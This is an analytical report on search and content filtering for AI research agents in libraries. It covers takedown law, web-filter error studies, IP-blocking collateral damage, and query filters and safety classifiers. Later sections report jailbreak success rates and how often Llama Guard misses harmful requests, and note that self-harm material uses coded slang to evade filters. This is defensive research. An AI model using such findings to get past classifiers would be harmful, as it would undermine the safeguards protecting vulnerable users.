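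Google Search received copyright complaints about more than 5 billion links in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. One company, Link-Busters, reported over 3.2 billion of them on behalf of book publishers and others. Google removed about 54% of the reported links. Another 35% were not yet in its index, so Google put them on a blocklist to keep them from appearing later. About 8% were repeats, and Google took no action on the remaining 3%.

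The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act gives search companies a reason to err toward removing links. It protects a company from paying damages if the company promptly takes down links after a proper complaint. A company therefore risks much more by leaving up an infringing link than by taking down a lawful one. Google processes removal requests in about six hours on average, and TorrentFreak infers that software approves most of them.

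The best-known study of errors in takedown requests is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield. They took a random sample from 108 million requests in Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices. Nearly all the requests concerned Google's web search. In about 4.2% of the sample, the link plainly did not lead to the work named in the complaint. More than a quarter raised some question about validity, for instance because the use might have been lawful or the complaint was too vague to check. The larger figure therefore includes requests that may have been valid, and both figures include requests that Google would have turned down.

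If 4.2% of the links reported to Bing in the first half of 2026 were as plainly wrong, the total would be about 10.7 million. Bing rejected 728,610, or roughly a fifteenth of that. The comparison is crude because Microsoft's count leaves out complaints it discards as defective before logging them, and because the mix of senders has changed since the study. Link-Busters, which now dominates the total at Google, mostly targets pirate libraries, and TorrentFreak considers it accurate. The true number of bad requests may well be lower than 10.7 million, but Bing's acceptance rate is not evidence that the accepted requests were correct.

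Google has turned down some absurd removal requests. A film studio asked it to remove the IMDb page for one of its own films. A British driving school wanted a competitor's homepage removed because both schools listed their teaching locations alphabetically. TorrentFreak observes that Google is good at catching mistakes like these when the target has a certain audience and reputation. Owners of small, obscure sites probably face a greater risk of wrongful removal.

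Site owners are also less likely to find out about a removal. Google says that it often doesn't know who owns a site or how to reach them, so it notifies only owners who have registered with its Search Console. Others can look for the complaint on Lumen. An owner can file a counter-notice, and Google may then restore the link. But owners who don't know about a removal won't file one, so counts of successful appeals would understate the number of mistaken removals.

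Google approves privacy requests less often. People in Poland sent it nearly 24,200 removal requests in 2025, most about false content, and it approves about half, according to Polskie Radio. Google could judge 24,200 requests individually, which it couldn't do with 5 billion, but the lower approval rate doesn't prove that its decisions are better.

A library agent that uses Google or Bing inherits all these removals, including the mistaken ones. The library's staff would have no list of them, and the notice at the foot of the results page may never reach the model.

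### Legal duties in Britain and the United States

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires search services to reduce the risk that people will encounter illegal material, and that children will encounter certain legal but harmful material. The duties cover what appears in the results and what a person reaches by clicking on one, but not pages that take a second click on the destination site.

Ofcom's *Protecting people from online suicide and self-harm material* (2025) sets out practical steps for search services. Once a service knows of illegal suicide or self-harm material, it should act, which could mean ranking the material lower or leaving it out of results. It should also show crisis information when someone searches for suicide or suicide methods. For children, it should use safe search settings to exclude harmful material even if that material is legal, and also show crisis information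 for searches about self-harm and eating disorders. Ofcom can fine companies that don't comply and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to block a site.

Ofcom's wording allows either lower ranking or removal, and the choice matters most for a forum devoted to suicide. Ofcom opened an investigation into one soon after the first duties took effect in March 2025. Demotion would help keep such a forum away from someone searching for advice on depression, but a person who types the forum's name would probably still find it near the top, because few other pages match. Removal would close that route but also hide the forum from a parent trying to understand what their child has been reading.

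These rules can apply to AI products too. In an open letter in November 2024, Ofcom told companies that generative AI tools count as search services if they let people search more than one website or database. The one-click limit may not help the operator of such a tool much. If an agent follows four links and quotes the fourth page, the user sees that content in the agent's own answer without clicking on anything.

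In the United States, the Children's Internet Protection Act puts the duty to filter on libraries rather than search engines. Their filters must block obscene images and child sexual abuse images for everyone, and images harmful to minors for minors. Librarians and others challenged the Act, arguing that filters also block lawful material, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 2003 in *United States v. American Library Association*. In the lead opinion, Chief Justice Rehnquist answered this objection partly by noting that an adult can ask a librarian to unblock a site or turn off the filter. Justice Kennedy, who agreed with the result, added that if a library could not do this, it might face a new challenge over how the law worked in practice.

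The law covers only images, so it doesn't require a library to filter an agent's written answers. If a library filters them anyway, the reasoning in the 2003 case is a useful guide, because it depended on adults being able to get past the filter's mistakes by asking a librarian. When a vendor's filter settings caused the errors in Summon Research Assistant, a librarian at the desk had no way to turn the filter off. The ruling was about conditions on funding, so it doesn't make such a product unlawful, but it does suggest that a library should ask its vendor for a way to turn the filter off.

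### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU's main law on online services, the Digital Services Act, places extra duties on any "very large online search engine". The European Commission put ChatGPT in that category on 31 August 2026. Only Google Search and Bing had that status before.

A service qualifies when it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. The figure rose to 185.6 million in the six months to 30 September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The Commission lists Google Search at 364 million and Bing at 119 million, but the companies supply these figures and the Commission doesn't vouch for how they were counted, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

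OpenAI has four months from notification to comply. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* puts the deadline in January 2027, while PPC Land puts it at the end of December. OpenAI must then assess and reduce the risks its service poses in areas including illegal content, harm to minors, users' mental health and elections. It must also undergo yearly independent audits, give approved researchers access to data, and publish an archive of its advertisements. Fines can reach 6% of global revenue.

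These duties concern the risks of the service, so OpenAI could respond by retraining the model, changing what its search returns, or both. The first visible consequences may be slow. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and fined it almost exactly two years later for failing to assess risks from illegal products.

It is disputed how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers some prompts by searching the web and others from its training. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the designation covers only the part that searches. In Stan's example, which draws on Politico's reporting, a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the Act, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

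Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, read the Commission's powers more broadly. They write that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that the Act requires OpenAI to assess "related systems" as well as the service itself. They think the chat function could count as one. Even if it doesn't, they expect the Commission to be able to examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources.

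Before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) went further in *Between search and platform*, arguing that ChatGPT works as a search engine even with web search off, because it absorbed much of the internet in training and meets the same need for information. This stretches the legal definition, which requires a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", because a model answering from its training doesn't search any websites. They cite a passage in the EU's AI Act in support, but it describes a chatbot that performs searches and combines the results with its existing knowledge, which fits only ChatGPT with search on.

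Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, points out in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the Act regulates intermediaries, which pass on other people's content and stay broadly neutral about it. A chatbot fits the Act awkwardly under either reading, because most of its output is its own. Stan suggests that this is why the Commission avoided the other available label, "platform", which could have implied that a model's answers are third-party material for which OpenAI isn't liable.

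The narrow reading would leave more than half of ChatGPT queries outside the rules, based on an estimate cited by Lorente and Gardhouse that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of them. The model often determines whether a search is run, so the same question could be covered one time and not the next. The search function is also hard to assess separately from the model, given the evidence that models refuse less often when they can retrieve.

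A library's agent has far fewer than 45 million users, and one restricted to licensed articles wouldn't search all websites, even in principle. The announcement concerns ChatGPT and doesn't mention the web search tool that OpenAI sells to programmers.

### What an agent's operator can copy

Crisis messages are the easiest of the search engines' measures to copy. The library's software can show a fixed message with a helpline number whenever a patron's words suggest a risk of suicide, regardless of what the model writes. The software should check the patron's own words, because the agent may turn "I can't see the point any more" into a query about depression statistics.

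When a classifier flags a query or a draft answer in Bing's AI features, Microsoft may also withhold the generated text and send the user to ordinary search results. A library could do the same. A student who asked about lynching would then get a list of articles rather than the error that Summon Research Assistant gave.

An operator with its own index can easily remove sites outright by applying outside lists, such as the warnings about pharmacies. An operator who rents a search tool usually has only the site lists that come with it, and OpenAI's limit of 100 domains is too low for most such outside lists.

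A library can also use an optional filter, but it can't assume that its existing one covers the agent. An administrator locks Google SafeSearch by redirecting Google's web addresses on the devices and networks they manage. An agent's searches normally leave from a vendor's servers, so the lock would not affect them. The operator has to set a filter in the search request itself, if the search service offers one. A search company that judges location by where a query comes from may also apply the law of the server's country rather than the user's.

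Demotion is much less effective with agents than with people, because people mostly look at the first few results, whereas an agent may read dozens and then search again. An agent may also trigger the exception for clear intent by accident. If a patron asks why a friend keeps mentioning a certain website, the agent may search for the site by name, and a ranking system like Bing's could treat that as a deliberate request for it. An operator could discard everything below a certain rank or quality score, but that turns demotion into removal and causes the overblocking that search companies use demotion to avoid. Warnings beside a link help only if the search tool passes them on and the agent repeats them.

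Delisting by name is the hardest to reproduce. If an employer asks an agent about a job applicant who has had an old news story delisted, a search for the applicant's name won't return the story. But the agent may then search for the applicant's former company, find the story, and report it under the applicant's name. The operator can't easily prevent this, because it doesn't have the search company's list of delisted pages.

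An operator who removes pages should also give site owners a way to object. Site owners can check whether Google SafeSearch has filtered a page by searching with the filter on and off. Nobody outside the library could run that test on its agent, so the operator would need to publish which sites it blocks, or answer owners who ask.

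## How often search and web filters get it wrong

Researchers have been measuring the mistakes of web filters since the early 2000s. Most tested pornography filters, because American law required many schools and libraries to install one. Those products are long out of date, and none of the studies covers pages that AI agents read, which a later section discusses. But some of the studies used far larger samples than the refusal tests described above, and the causes of error they found still apply.

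### What a stricter setting gains

Richardson, Resnick and colleagues (2002), in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, imitated the way teenagers search. They ran 24 searches for health information and six for pornography, and sorted the results into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and 1,004 others. They also added a list of 586 popular health sites for teenagers. Then they tested seven filters, six of which were common in schools and libraries, at two or three levels of strictness. These are the averages:

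| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

From the loosest setting to the strictest, underblocking fell from 13% to 9% while overblocking of health sites rose about seventeenfold. The last step has by far the worst tradeoff. If we apply the averages to the sites from the searches, moving from the loosest setting to the moderate one blocks about 90 more health sites and 15 more pornographic ones. Moving from there to the strictest setting blocks about 470 more health sites and only five more pornographic ones. The pornography that a loose filter misses probably looks much like ordinary pages, so a filter can catch it only by blocking many ordinary pages too.

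KFF's *See No Evil* (2002) found that filters can block pornography without much loss of health information, provided that nobody sets them at their strictest. That is fair for health information in general, but the filters blocked much more information on subjects such as contraception than on subjects such as diabetes. Even at the loosest setting, they blocked about 10% of the health sites found with terms such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". At the moderate setting, they blocked between 20% and 27% of results for such terms, according to PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002).

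A low error rate can also affect many people. In an earlier KFF survey, which PBS NewsHour also covers, nearly half of the 15- to 17-year-olds who had looked for health information online said a filter had blocked them from a site that wasn't pornographic. That is consistent with an error rate of 1.4%, because someone who opens 50 health sites behind such a filter has about an even chance of being blocked from at least one, if the errors are independent.

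Richardson and colleagues concluded that a filter's setting affects access to health information more than the choice of product does. Resnick told reporters that schools and libraries should therefore choose their settings through a public process.

### Why most blocked pages can be harmless

Pornography made up 13% of the results that Richardson and colleagues collected, because they searched for it on purpose. It is much rarer in a random sample of the web, so a filter's mistakes there would be a different mix of missed pornography and wrongly blocked pages.

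The best evidence comes from a lawsuit over the Child Online Protection Act of 1998, which required commercial pornography sites to check visitors' ages. To defend the law, the US Justice Department had to show that filters were not a good enough alternative, so it had an interest in finding fault with them. The statistician Philip Stark designed the department's study and describes it in *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*.

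Stark drew random samples of pages from MSN's search index in 2005 and Google's in 2006. Stark also sampled from about 1.3 billion searches made on AOL, MSN and Yahoo in a single week, and used the 685 most popular queries from the keyword service Wordtracker. A team opened the pages, sorted the 63,105 that worked, and tested 15 filter settings. The other side in the case relied largely on convenience samples. One of its studies took pages from a Google search for "free adult sex", where a filter that blocks almost everything would look accurate.

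The strictest filter was AOL's "Mature Teen" setting. In Google's index it missed 8.9% of adult pages and blocked 22.6% of clean ones. To see what this means, take 100,000 random pages from the index:

1. Adult pages make up 1.1% of the index, so there are 1,100 adult pages and 98,900 clean ones.
2. The filter catches 91.1% of the adult pages, which is about 1,002.
3. It also blocks 22.6% of the clean pages, which is about 22,351.
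4. Dividing 22,351 by 1,002 gives about 22 clean pages blocked for each adult page.

With base rate *b*, underblocking *u* and overblocking *o*, the general formula is

clean pages blocked per adult page blocked = *o*(1 − *b*) / [(1 − *u*)*b*].

This is another form of the earlier formula for the share of wrong blocks. A ratio of 22 to 1 means that about 96% of the blocks are wrong. The new form is useful because it separates two factors. The first, *o*/(1 − *u*), depends on the filter's error rates. The second, (1 − *b*)/*b*, is the number of clean pages for every adult page before filtering, which is about 90 in Google's index. At that base rate, a filter that catches 91% of adult pages has to keep its overblocking to about 1% just to block as many adult pages as clean ones.

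The ratio for the same AOL setting falls steeply as adult pages become more common:

| Pages tested | Adult pages | Underblocking | Overblocking | Clean pages blocked per adult page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's index | 1.1% | 8.9% | 22.6% | 22 |
| Results of ordinary searches | 1.7% | 6.2% | 12.5% | 7.6 |
| Results of the most popular queries | 14.1% | 1.3% | 19.6% | 1.1 |

The last two ratios are Stark's; recalculating them from the rounded percentages in the table gives 7.7 and 1.2. Most of the fall in the ratio from the first row to the last comes from the change in the base rate. If the filter had kept the error rates it had on Google's index, the ratio for popular queries would still have dropped to about 1.5.

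An operator who filters a whole index in advance would remove pages at roughly the first ratio, but users would never have requested most of those pages. The ratio for ordinary searches better reflects what users lose.

AOL's setting was unusually blunt, and other filters did much better:

| Filter setting | Google's index: missed / wrongly blocked | Ordinary searches: missed / wrongly blocked | Popular queries: missed / wrongly blocked |
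|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Mature Teen | 8.9% / 22.6% | 6.2% / 12.5% | 1.3% / 19.6% |
| MSN Pornography | 16.8% / 19.6% | 21.4% / 4.4% | 2.7% / 13.3% |
| SafeEyes | 16.2% / 3.3% | 13.7% / 1.9% | 2.0% / 16.5% |
| Norton Default | 60.2% / 1.4% | 42.1% / 0.8% | 9.9% / 4.8% |

On Google's index, SafeEyes missed about as many adult pages as the MSN setting but wrongly blocked only a sixth as many clean ones. So the choice of product can matter a lot, despite what Richardson and colleagues found with a different set of filters. Any one filter has a trade-off between underblocking and overblocking, but a bad filter can be worse than a good one on both counts. All 15 settings still blocked more clean pages than adult ones on Google's index. The filter with the lowest ratio blocked about 1.8 clean pages for every adult page, and it missed 28% of adult pages.

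The table also shows that a filter's error rates vary with the type of search. SafeEyes wrongly blocked 1.9% of clean results in ordinary searches and 16.5% in popular ones. More than a third of the popular searches returned adult pages, and the clean pages among their results presumably used similar words. A library that tested SafeEyes on random pages and adjusted only for the higher share of adult pages in popular searches would have expected it to block about one clean page for every four adult ones. It actually blocked about as many clean pages as adult ones. An operator should test a filter on the pages that its own users' searches return, because error rates measured on another collection may not apply.

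Filters also appear to fail more often when failures are counted by search rather than by page. AOL's setting missed 6.2% of adult results in ordinary searches, but it apparently let at least one through in 15.6% of the searches that returned any. For Norton's default setting, the per-search rate was 51.6%. This rate matters for an agent that reads every result on a page.

The estimates for Google's index are based on only about 110 adult pages, so a difference of a few percentage points in underblocking means little. Stark has apologised for the age of the data. Neither the share of adult pages nor the error rates should be taken as current, but the formula doesn't depend on either.

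### One filter, three error rates

Adult pages are rarer still in the results of searches for schoolwork. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2003), a digital rights group, searched for topics from the official curriculums of California, Massachusetts and North Carolina, then checked 973,215 of the resulting pages against two filters that schools used. N2H2's Bess blocked 3.24% of them. SurfControl blocked 0.28% with the set of categories that its vendor said most schools used, and 70% with every category switched on, though EFF thought few schools would do that.

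EFF also reports "overblocking rates" of 97% to 99%. These are the share of blocked pages that the law didn't require schools to block, not the share of legitimate pages that the filters blocked. The researchers judged that the law covered three pages in a sample of 294 that Bess had blocked. At that rate, the law covered about 320 of all the pages Bess blocked, or one in every 3,000 pages that the searches returned. When such pages are that rare, a filter that wrongly blocks about 3% of the rest will be wrong in 99% of its blocks.

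The legal standard was also strict, since it covers only certain images. Schools often want to block more, including chat sites and pages about weapons. By the vendors' own category definitions, the filters mislabelled between a third and a half of the pages they blocked. SurfControl labelled a guide to punctuation as sexually explicit, perhaps because of the word "period".

A critic of Bess could therefore have accurately said that it was wrong 99% of the time, and its vendor that it wrongly blocked 3% of pages. To interpret a vendor's accuracy claim, readers need to know which pages are in the denominator and whose definition of a mistake it uses.

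### School filters since 2023

School filters still work much the same way. A vendor sorts websites into categories, and each school district decides which categories to block. Reporters obtained records from 16 American districts for The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024). The filters had logged over 1.9 billion blocks in about a month.

That total includes parts of pages, such as a single advert, and it can't be turned into an error rate. In the 13 districts that supplied categories, pornography was never among the ten most-blocked. Games and social media were blocked far more often. Most of those blocks reflect policy, such as keeping pupils from playing games in class, rather than error. Others look like mistakes. Forsyth County in Georgia, which blocks relatively few categories, blocked videos about Picasso and a physics lesson.

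A third group of blocks falls between policy and error. The Rockwood district in Missouri blocks a category called "human sexuality". The records list almost 50 sites in it, none of which hosted pornographic images. One is The Trevor Project, which offers suicide prevention resources to LGBTQ young people. After individual requests, Rockwood unblocked it for high schools but not for younger pupils. The filter had labelled the site correctly by its own definition, so a more accurate classifier would not have helped. The Markup found that districts often choose categories without knowing everything they contain, because vendors treat that information as proprietary. Ten of the 16 districts gave students no way to appeal against a block.

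These districts are not typical, because The Markup started with the 15 districts that had banned the most books (*How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools*, 2024). The records also don't separate students from staff and guests. Officials in two districts said some of the most embarrassing examples, including a dictionary site and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention website, were blocked only for guests.

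Surveys are broader, but they measure how many people run into blocks rather than how often the filters err. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, surveyed students, parents and teachers between June and August 2024, including 1,316 high school students, according to CDT's *Out of Step* (2025). About 70% of both teachers and students said filters get in the way of assignments, according to The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is ‘More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* (2025). In the previous year's survey, 57% of teachers said so.

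Three-quarters of the teachers also said that students use workarounds to reach the unfiltered internet. One Rockwood student simply opened blocked files on her phone and emailed them to herself. Tests that run a list of addresses through a filter don't measure workarounds, so underblocking in a real school is probably higher than the tests show. Workarounds also mean that wrong blocks do the most harm to students who have no other device or connection.

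### Results that disappear without notice

A school filter usually shows the student a message when it blocks something. Edelman's *Empirical Analysis of Google SafeSearch* (2003), which compared Google's results with the filter on and off, found that Google instead moved the next result up to fill the gap. A notice at the top of the page showed that the filter was on, but a searcher couldn't tell whether it had removed anything.

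Edelman ran about 2,500 searches and found 15,796 web addresses that appeared in the ordinary results but not in the filtered ones. They included the Israeli Prime Minister's Office, the US Congress's index of legislation and Northeastern University's home page. Filtering removed at least one of the top ten results from 16% of searches for American states and their capitals, and at least one of the top 100 from 98% of them.

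The 15,796 total is a count, not an error rate, and it includes some arguably explicit pages. Edelman acknowledges choosing the search terms ad hoc, so they don't represent what people usually search for. But the study shows that the omissions went far beyond pornography and seemed close to random on sensitive subjects. For the query "sexuality", the filter dropped six of the top ten results. It removed a peer-reviewed journal on the subject but kept a scholarly society's site.

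About 26.7% of the missing addresses were also absent from Google's cache, its store of saved copies. Google's staff told Edelman that the filter left out any page without a saved copy, presumably because the software had nothing to check. A site could therefore be left out because it had asked search engines' crawlers to stay away. The filter omitted these pages because it couldn't read them, not because it misjudged their content. Any filter needs a rule for pages it can't read, and that rule can cause a large share of its errors.

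Silent omission also biases the complaints a company receives, because people notice explicit pages that get through but not harmless ones that are missing. When Edelman began, Google's help pages explained how to report an explicit site that the filter had missed, but not one it had wrongly removed. Google added the second procedure by April 2003. A company that tunes its filter according to complaints will tend to make it stricter than its users would want.

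Google has since changed the filter's settings, so the 2003 counts are weak evidence of how it performs today. One old problem seems to persist, though. According to Google's advice to site owners, an age check that blocks its crawler can still get a whole site filtered. Edelman's method still works, and an operator can apply it to an agent by running the same queries with a filter on and off and reading the results that disappear. Edelman also suggested that Google tell searchers how many results it had removed. A search tool could give an agent the same count, and the agent could then warn the user that its answer may be incomplete.

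### Coded words and disputed pages

Pornography is fairly easy to recognise, but material that encourages self-injury is harder. *One Click Away* (2024), a study by Jussim, Finkelstein and colleagues for the British regulator Ofcom, reports on searches for 30 terms related to self-injury, suicide and eating disorders. The researchers used the web, image and video searches of Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo and AOL in March 2023, and collected up to 100 results from each search. Of the 37,647 results, 22% celebrated, glorified or gave instructions for self-injurious behaviour, and about as many aimed to prevent it.

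The 22% is closer to a base rate of harmful results after the search engines' ordinary ranking and removals than to a failure rate for safe-search filters, which the researchers had turned off for the web searches. Ranking doesn't seem to have helped much, since the harmful share of the top five results was also 22%. Google's web search did better with the first result, which promoted harm in 7% of cases.

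Coded slang accounts for 19 of the 22 percentage points of harmful results, and ordinary terms account for the other three. People who share this material use slang so that filters won't catch it. The study gives the example of an imaginary society that disapproves of dancing, where enthusiasts would write "d@nse" instead of "dance". Few reliable pages use the slang, so search engines have few other relevant results to return. Jussim and colleagues say that harmful results are six times more likely with coded terms. That figure appears to come from dividing 19 by 3, in which case it also depends on how many of the 30 terms were slang. It is believable that coded terms return more harmful results, but how many more is uncertain.

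The 22% therefore applies to searches by people who already know the slang, or who have picked up a term without knowing what it means. It would be a poor estimate of what people find when they search for help in plain English. For an agent, the risk depends partly on whether the model repeats a user's slang in its query or translates it into ordinary words.

The coders often disagreed. Two people independently placed each result in one of five categories, with no more than a minute to decide, and they agreed on 69% of results overall and 63% of those for suicide. A video in which a woman describes working in a psychiatric hospital went to a third person because one coder had called it prevention and the other ambiguous. Many of the disagreements were presumably this mild. Still, a filter that matched one coder perfectly would be wrong on about three results in ten when judged by the other.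 Error rates for filters on this kind of material therefore can't be as clear-cut as those for pornography filters.

The pornography figures are clear-cut partly because Stark excluded the difficult pages. Stark measured overblocking only on pages with no nudity and no reference to sex, which left out 890 pages between these and pornography, such as those showing genitals in an artistic or educational context. We expect filters to make the most mistakes on these pages, judging by the results for "condoms" and "safe sex", so Stark's overblocking rates are probably too low for a library whose patrons look up sexual health.

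Blocking whole sites would not solve the problem either. Three social media platforms accounted for 59% of the harmful results in the Ofcom study. An operator that blocked them would remove those results but also lose everything else on the platforms, including posts by people who have recovered.

### Blocks on shared addresses

The largest recent errors come from filters that block IP addresses without looking at any page. An IP address identifies a server on the network, and thousands of unrelated websites can share one. Since February 2025, Spanish internet providers have been blocking shared addresses during football matches, under a court order that the league LALIGA uses against pirate streams.

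The nonprofit Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) measured the effects of address blocking in Spain between January and June 2026. Volunteers there run its software, which tries to connect to a list of websites. OONI counted an address as blocked if, within an hour, more than 90% of attempts from a Spanish network failed while nearly all attempts from a server in Germany succeeded. It also counted addresses where one provider had intercepted the connection. It then looked up which of 9.2 million domains used those addresses.

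According to OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, the blocks affected 554,507 domains at least once, about 6% of those tested. In many match hours, blocking just 4 to 20 IP addresses affected over 400,000 domains. The affected sites included Amnesty International in Ireland, the Australian Senate and Princeton Public Library.

About 90% of the affected domains used the main network of Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites through a small pool of addresses. One address at the website builder Squarespace accounted for 18,592 more. Amazon had more than twice as many blocked addresses as Cloudflare's main network but only about 2% of the affected domains, because it tends to give each customer a separate address.

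The total includes the pirate sites themselves. It also includes domains with only some addresses confirmed as blocked, and a few of those domains may have stayed reachable. But OONI could detect blocks only on the addresses its volunteers happened to test, and it considers the total an underestimate. Cloudflare, which has an interest in the result, paid for part of the research, though OONI says it worked independently. Most providers lifted the blocks soon after each match, so a typical site was unreachable for a few hours at a time.

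Blocking by address doesn't always do this much damage. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) examined lists of addresses that a security company had flagged, for example for attempts to guess passwords. Almost half of the flagged addresses hosted only one domain, and the paper concluded that such lists now cause minimal collateral damage. Both findings can be true because most addresses host few sites, but a handful host tens of thousands, and pirates who use a service like Cloudflare share those crowded addresses. An operator therefore can't estimate a blocklist's harm from its length or from the effect of a typical entry.

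Italy's system does less damage at any one moment, but its blocks last much longer. Under its Piracy Shield platform, internet providers must block an address or domain within 30 minutes of a rights holder's report, and nobody checks the report first. The regulator doesn't publish the list. Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues (*90th Minute*, 2025) checked a leaked copy against two public lookup tools. The copy contained 10,918 IP addresses, 98.6% of which were still blocked in June 2025.

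The researchers found 7,114 previously unreported domain names that the blocks affected in whole or in part. Only 1,931 of these returned a page. The researchers inspected those by hand and classed 510 as unrelated to streaming and 617 as streaming sites, but could not classify the other 804. The unrelated sites included a car mechanic, a nunnery and a telehealth programme. Blocks on IP addresses, rather than on domain names, cut off all but two of the 510. The figure of 510 is a minimum because the researchers could not classify most of the 7,114 names.

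Many of these errors arose after the original block, which may well have been correct at the time. Pirates rent an address and later leave it, and the hosting company then gives it to someone else. One Portuguese hosting firm noticed the problem only when it lost email contact with its Italian customers. Affected domains stayed blocked for about 320 days on average. Any blocklist, including a list of sites that an agent may not open, can become outdated this way unless someone removes old entries or gives them an expiry date.

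The blocks in Italy also missed much of what they were meant to stop. Sommese and colleagues followed 6,630 of the blocked domain names and found that 4,039 later pointed to at least one new address not on the list. They suspect the pirates moved to get around the blocks, leaving the old addresses blocked for whoever rented them next.

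## Filtering queries, indexes and retrievers for an agent

School and library web filters can check little besides a page or its address. The operator of an agent can also check the user's request and the agent's queries. If it runs its own index, it can inspect documents before anyone searches for them. The operator has to decide which of these to check and what to do when a check fails.

### Checking the query

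A query filter checks each query the agent writes before it reaches the search engine. The software passes the query to a classifier, often a second language model. If the classifier labels the query safe, the search runs. If not, the software can rewrite the query, skip the search and let the agent continue, or end the run with a message to the user. A question that takes ten searches therefore needs ten extra classifier calls.

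Two studies tested the mildest response, skipping the search. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COMPASS*, used GPT-OSS-120B to filter the queries of two small agents. The other test, described earlier, comes from the work on the *SafeSearch* training method, in which Zhan and colleagues filtered the queries of an agent trained only for usefulness. These are the shares of harmful answers, averaged over the same three collections of harmful requests:

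| Agent | Model without search | Agent without filter | Agent with query filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Shen) | 45.9% | 52.1% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Shen) | 19.1% | 27.3% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained for usefulness (Zhan) | 37.4% | 52.0% | 48.8% |

The model can still answer from memory when a search is skipped, so this kind of filter should remove at most the harm that searching added. It removed roughly all of that harm for Shen's two agents but only about a fifth for Zhan's agent, possibly because the extra training had changed how the model answers as well as how it searches. The studies also used different graders, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

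One of Shen's results is better than this reasoning predicts. On jailbreak prompts, Qwen gave harmful answers 87% of the time without search and 70% of the time as a filtered agent. Perhaps the agent treated a blocked search as a sign to refuse. If so, the wording of the software's block message matters, and its effect would be easy to test.

Ending the run would stop more harmful answers, but the user would then lose the whole answer, rather than one search, to a single mistake. Rewriting the query is a compromise. If the agent searches for ways to track someone's phone secretly, the software could instead search for the law on stalking and advice on finding hidden trackers. A rewriter can also turn slang into ordinary words, which should lead to more reliable pages. But it might remove a detail the user needed, such as a chemical's exact name. Neither study tested rewriting.

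The classifier also needs the right information. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested this with Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to flag unsafe text. They took real web pages related to harmful acts and rated each from 1, for pages that oppose the act, to 5, for pages that directly enable it. Then they gave the classifier the user's request, the page, or both. They repeated the test with a neutral request to summarise the page, and with ordinary trivia questions. The table shows how often the classifier flagged each combination:

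| Request | Page | Request alone | Page alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Opposes the act | 96.8% | 37.0% | 83.3% |
| Harmful | Enables the act | 97.3% | 53.7% | 88.9% |
| Neutral summary | Opposes the act | 0% | 37.0% | 27.4% |
| Neutral summary | Enables the act | 0% | 53.7% | 42.2% |
| Trivia question | Answers the question | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |

When the user's request was openly harmful, it was by far the best evidence for the classifier, and adding the page made detection worse. An operator should therefore check the user's own words before any search and pass them to the query filter along with the query. But when the request was neutral, it contained nothing for the classifier to detect, even if the page was dangerous.

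The 97% also depends on how blunt the requests were. *RAR* (Buonocore and Parimbelli, 2025) tested Llama Guard 3 on a different collection with subtler unsafe questions, such as how to convince a patient to undergo experimental treatment without proper informed consent. The classifier rejected only 51.5% of the unsafe questions and accepted 97.8% of the safe ones.

Filtering seems to hinder ordinary users only slightly so far. Shen's query filter changed the agents' accuracy on three sets of factual questions by less than one percentage point on average. But those questions rarely sound dangerous, unlike the question from the patron who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Buonocore and Parimbelli's test is a better guide for that patron, because its safe questions covered the same subjects as its unsafe ones. Llama Guard rejected 2.2% of those safe questions.

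### Choosing what goes into the index

An operator with its own index can admit only documents it trusts. *CMIP-Forge*, the climate agent described earlier, searches a specialised collection, and so does the assistant for railway engineers in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026). The railway system also rejects questions that its collection doesn't cover. It turns the question and each retrieved passage into vectors and computes their cosine similarity, a score that approaches 1 as the two vectors point in the same direction. It rejects the question if the average score across the passages is below 0.3. It then compares the model's answer with the same passages and rejects the answer if the average is below 0.5.

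Averaging passage scores can reject a question that the collection answers well. Suppose five passages score 0.62, 0.25, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.16. The first may contain exactly what the engineer needs, but the average is 0.29, so the question is rejected. A rule that used the highest score would accept it.

A harmful question can also score high on similarity, which only measures whether the question is on topic. A medical collection has to cover poisons, so a question about poisoning someone would match it closely. A curated collection helps far more against false or planted pages than against harmful questions, because somebody has vetted each source. However, the agent can't answer from anything the staff haven't added.

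The alternative is to take in a wider range of documents and label them:

1. The software splits each document into passages, because the retriever usually returns passages rather than whole documents.
2. A classifier reads each passage and assigns a label, such as "explicit" or "hazardous chemistry", perhaps with a probability.
3. The index stores the label beside the passage's vector, along with the classifier's version and the date.
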